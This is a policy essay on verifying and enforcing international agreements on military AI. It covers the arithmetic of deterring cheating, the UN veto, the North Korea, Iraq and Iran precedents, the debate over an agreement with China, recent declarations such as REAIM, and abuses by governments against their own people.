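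Designers could make military AI easier to inspect, for example by giving every armed drone a separate weapon-release unit that inspectors may open. Vaynman and Volpe do not expect this. They predict that limits on AI capabilities will face "insurmountable challenges" and recommend rules on behaviour instead, because other states can observe what a system does without reading its code. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how armed uncrewed ships should act near other vessels. Under such rules, however, a state learns of a violation only after the damage is done. Vaynman and Volpe's prediction is based on only five technologies. Instruments that reveal only a hash would weaken it, but no army is known to have accepted one on its weapons.

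### When cheating pays

Even a state that accepts inspectors may decide that a violation is worth the risk. Suppose it gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below one third. At a 30% chance of detection it is 7 − 6 = +1, and at 40% it is 6 − 8 = −2.

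A government that expects to win a war by cheating may gain 100 instead of 10, and inspectors would then need to detect cheating more than 83% of the time to deter it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that can arm quickly needs closer monitoring because it may finish before anyone notices. This would apply to drones that need only new software, since few weapons can be ready faster.

The calculation assumes that every detected violation is punished. If other states punish only half of the violations they detect, and a cheating state keeps its gain unless punished, a 40% chance of detection means only a 20% chance of punishment. Cheating is then worth 8 − 4 = +4, and inspectors would have to catch more than two thirds of violations to deter it. If other states punish fewer than a third of the violations they detect, even perfect inspection cannot deter cheating.

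### Who would impose the cost

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia, which have some of the most advanced military AI, can each veto either measure. Each could therefore block punishment of itself or a friendly state.

The UN Security Council has had three long disputes over nuclear weapons in countries without a veto, including one over North Korea. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions and tightened them for a decade, but North Korea kept its bombs. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions.

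Iraq suffered far more. The Council ordered it to disarm in 1991 and kept it under sanctions for twelve years. The United States and Britain then invaded without a new Council decision, after the banned programmes had stopped. A dictator who compares the two cases might conclude that it is safest to finish the weapon quickly.

Iran's case is more mixed. UN sanctions from 2006 helped persuade it to accept strict limits and inspections in the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. This record gives a government reason to fear that the other side will punish it even if it complies, or will use what inspectors learn to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman think the second fear explains why the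 2015 deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

The Iran deal included a way around the veto. If one of the parties reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so an ally of Iran could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A treaty on military AI could copy the procedure. This would give the accuser a legal basis for sanctions, though sanctions hurt only if the violator's main trading partners apply them.

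Great powers usually punish a breach by committing the same breach in return. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. With military AI, retaliation would be quick, because a rival could load an autonomous mode onto its own drones within hours. That speed makes the threat credible, but it also means a false accusation could end the treaty overnight. Retaliation works best when the two sides have similar forces and the violation harms the side that can retaliate, so it offers little to a small neighbour.

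### Whether China would keep an agreement

Some American strategists think the United States should not even try for an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make four main points:

- American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, whereas the Chinese Communist Party can ignore them, so a treaty would bind only one side.
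- China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up.
- Inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help a hacker at noon.
- Germany broke the disarmament terms of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet Union repeatedly broke arms treaties.

The article calls for the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making equipment and access to models instead. It discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section on the current state of AI, which includes the passage on inspection.

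Their first point is a good reason to refuse an agreement that relies on promises, but a weaker reason to refuse one with inspectors in both countries. The second applies to limits on developing AI, but not to a rule that a person must order each attack, which would leave America's lead in models and chips unchanged. The third applies much more to software than to data centres. It is also in tension with their own policy, since export controls require the United States to track the same chips that inspectors would count, without any right to look inside China. The article itself describes chips and cloud access getting past the present controls.

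Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful. They find that agreements depend on how desirable and feasible restraint is. States want limits on weapons that seem horrible or destabilising and have modest military value. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can obey it reliably, others can check it, and few countries have to join. The difference in military value explains why most states gave up chemical weapons but the nuclear powers kept their bombs. Clarity mattered in 1915 because an earlier treaty had banned gas only in projectiles, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Reliable obedience mattered in August 1940, when German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint both sides had shown over bombing cities collapsed.

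The historical record supports parts of both arguments. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that Germany's violations after Versailles were no secret, but the Allies lacked the will to respond. British and French officials also believed that intrusive supervision of Germany had worked while it lasted. Versailles is therefore stronger evidence about punishing breaches than about inspection. The Soviet germ-weapons programme strongly supports the case for distrust, but it grew under a treaty with no inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, with inspectors present, the superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States did not publicly accuse Russia of testing a banned missile until 2014, and it left the treaty five years later.

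That pattern suggests inspection helps, though states may accept inspectors mainly when they already intend to comply. Lamberth and Scharre's conditions explain more of the cases, partly because they are so numerous that almost any failure fits one of them. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, states have made arms agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so rivalry with China does not rule them out.

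A ban on autonomous drones does badly on most of these conditions. Armies value the drones highly, dozens of countries can make them, states disagree about how to define them, and a software fault could cause an accidental violation. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons does much better. Only nine countries have them, the rule is simple, and no leader is eager to hand over the decision. It fails on one condition because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, a rival could not observe what role AI plays in nuclear command.

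### What states have accepted so far

None of the recent agreements on military AI provides for outside checking.

| Text | Who accepted it | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024, led by the United States, without China or Russia | Ten measures, including legal reviews, testing and training |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
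| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | 45 states by July 2026, without the United States, China or Russia | Principles, audit trails and voluntary exchanges |
| US–China summit, September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | A channel for AI incidents, a military crisis memorandum and further talks |

The United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Its State Department called the contents "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. The declaration does call for auditable documentation, but for audit by a state's own defence personnel. When the first group of states endorsed a revised text that November, the U.S. State Department (2023) described the next steps as dialogue, shared practices, expert exchanges and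 help building capacity. The department hosted the endorsing states the following March, and they planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

The February version of the declaration had also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the November version left this out. When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that countries should develop military AI prudently. Their statement did not define human control or provide for inspections or data exchange. Either government would still find it awkward to disown the statement, which covers the use of AI that both have most reason to fear.

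REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. More than 50 countries endorsed the first outcome document and more than 60 the second, but at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that this was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), in an article of the same title, that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign.

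The list of endorsing states in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) later grew to 45. It includes Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan, which have all used armed drones in combat, but Israel and India are not on it. The declaration (REAIM, 2026) asks states to keep audit trails throughout a system's life and to consider methods such as digital forensics for investigating what went wrong. A national auditor would find such records very useful, but the text gives no outsider a right to see them. It mentions visits to facilities only "where feasible and consistent with national security".

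Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, and met again in Washington in September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they decided to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They also scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese statement gave few details. *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

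A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* sees a real incentive for China to support common practices on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication. But they also expect China to push ahead quickly with AI agents, which it regards as a chance to overtake its rivals.

The incident channel, the crisis memorandum and the REAIM exchanges are confidence-building measures, which can prevent a war that neither side wants. If an uncrewed Chinese ship rammed an American one because of a software fault, a quick explanation might stop both navies from firing. But the explanation would come from China, and the United States could not check it. These measures therefore help most with accidents and very little with deliberate abuse.

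Agreements without inspection may still lead to stronger ones. The superpowers set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their warships in 1972, fifteen years before they accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms agreements often build on earlier ones, and that legal status makes surprisingly little difference to whether states comply. As a modest next step, each side could show the other how it tests one harmless system, such as a rescue drone. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are also moving slowly, and the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 left open whether their text will be binding.

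### When the victims are a government's own people

Treaties between states work mainly because each side can hurt the other. If a government sends armed drones against its own protesters, the victims are not a party to the treaty. No foreign army suffers, and a foreign government could retaliate in kind only by attacking its own citizens.

Governments would also find inspection hardest to accept for AI that they use to watch and control their own people. Saddam resisted inspection most fiercely at the palaces and the security office, because openness there endangered his rule. A government that uses AI for domestic control will run it from similar offices. It has more to fear from an inspector who learns how its secret police work than from one who counts its missiles, and it can call the visit interference in its internal affairs.

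Few recent texts address the problem in detail. REAIM calls on states to respect human rights law as well as the laws of war, but it lets each state judge its own compliance. Most of the checking therefore falls to domestic courts, legislators and auditors.

Some outsiders would still have reasons to act. Neighbouring countries may have to take in the people who flee. A foreign supplier can lose customers and staff, or face lawsuits, if its software helps to crush a protest. Its government can also stop the exports. American law bars military aid to foreign units when there is credible information that they have committed gross violations of human rights. This pressure depends on the abusive government needing something from abroad, so it would affect the United States or China much less than it would a country that imports its drones.

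The UN Human Rights Council can order an investigation by majority vote, with no veto. It did so for Iran in November 2022, during a crackdown on protests led by women. Iran refused to admit the investigators, who relied on testimony, videos and other evidence gathered from outside the country. In 2025 they reported that the authorities were using drones and facial recognition to enforce the dress code for women. The investigators could publish their findings but had no power to stop the surveillance.

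Courts can punish individuals for crimes against humanity, whether committed in peacetime or in war. The International Criminal Court usually has jurisdiction only if the crimes took place in a member country or a member's citizen committed them. The Security Council can refer other cases to it, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. National courts can sometimes try cases that the ICC cannot. In January 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence colonel, to life in prison for crimes against humanity, including the torture of prisoners in Damascus. It could try him because he had moved to Germany.
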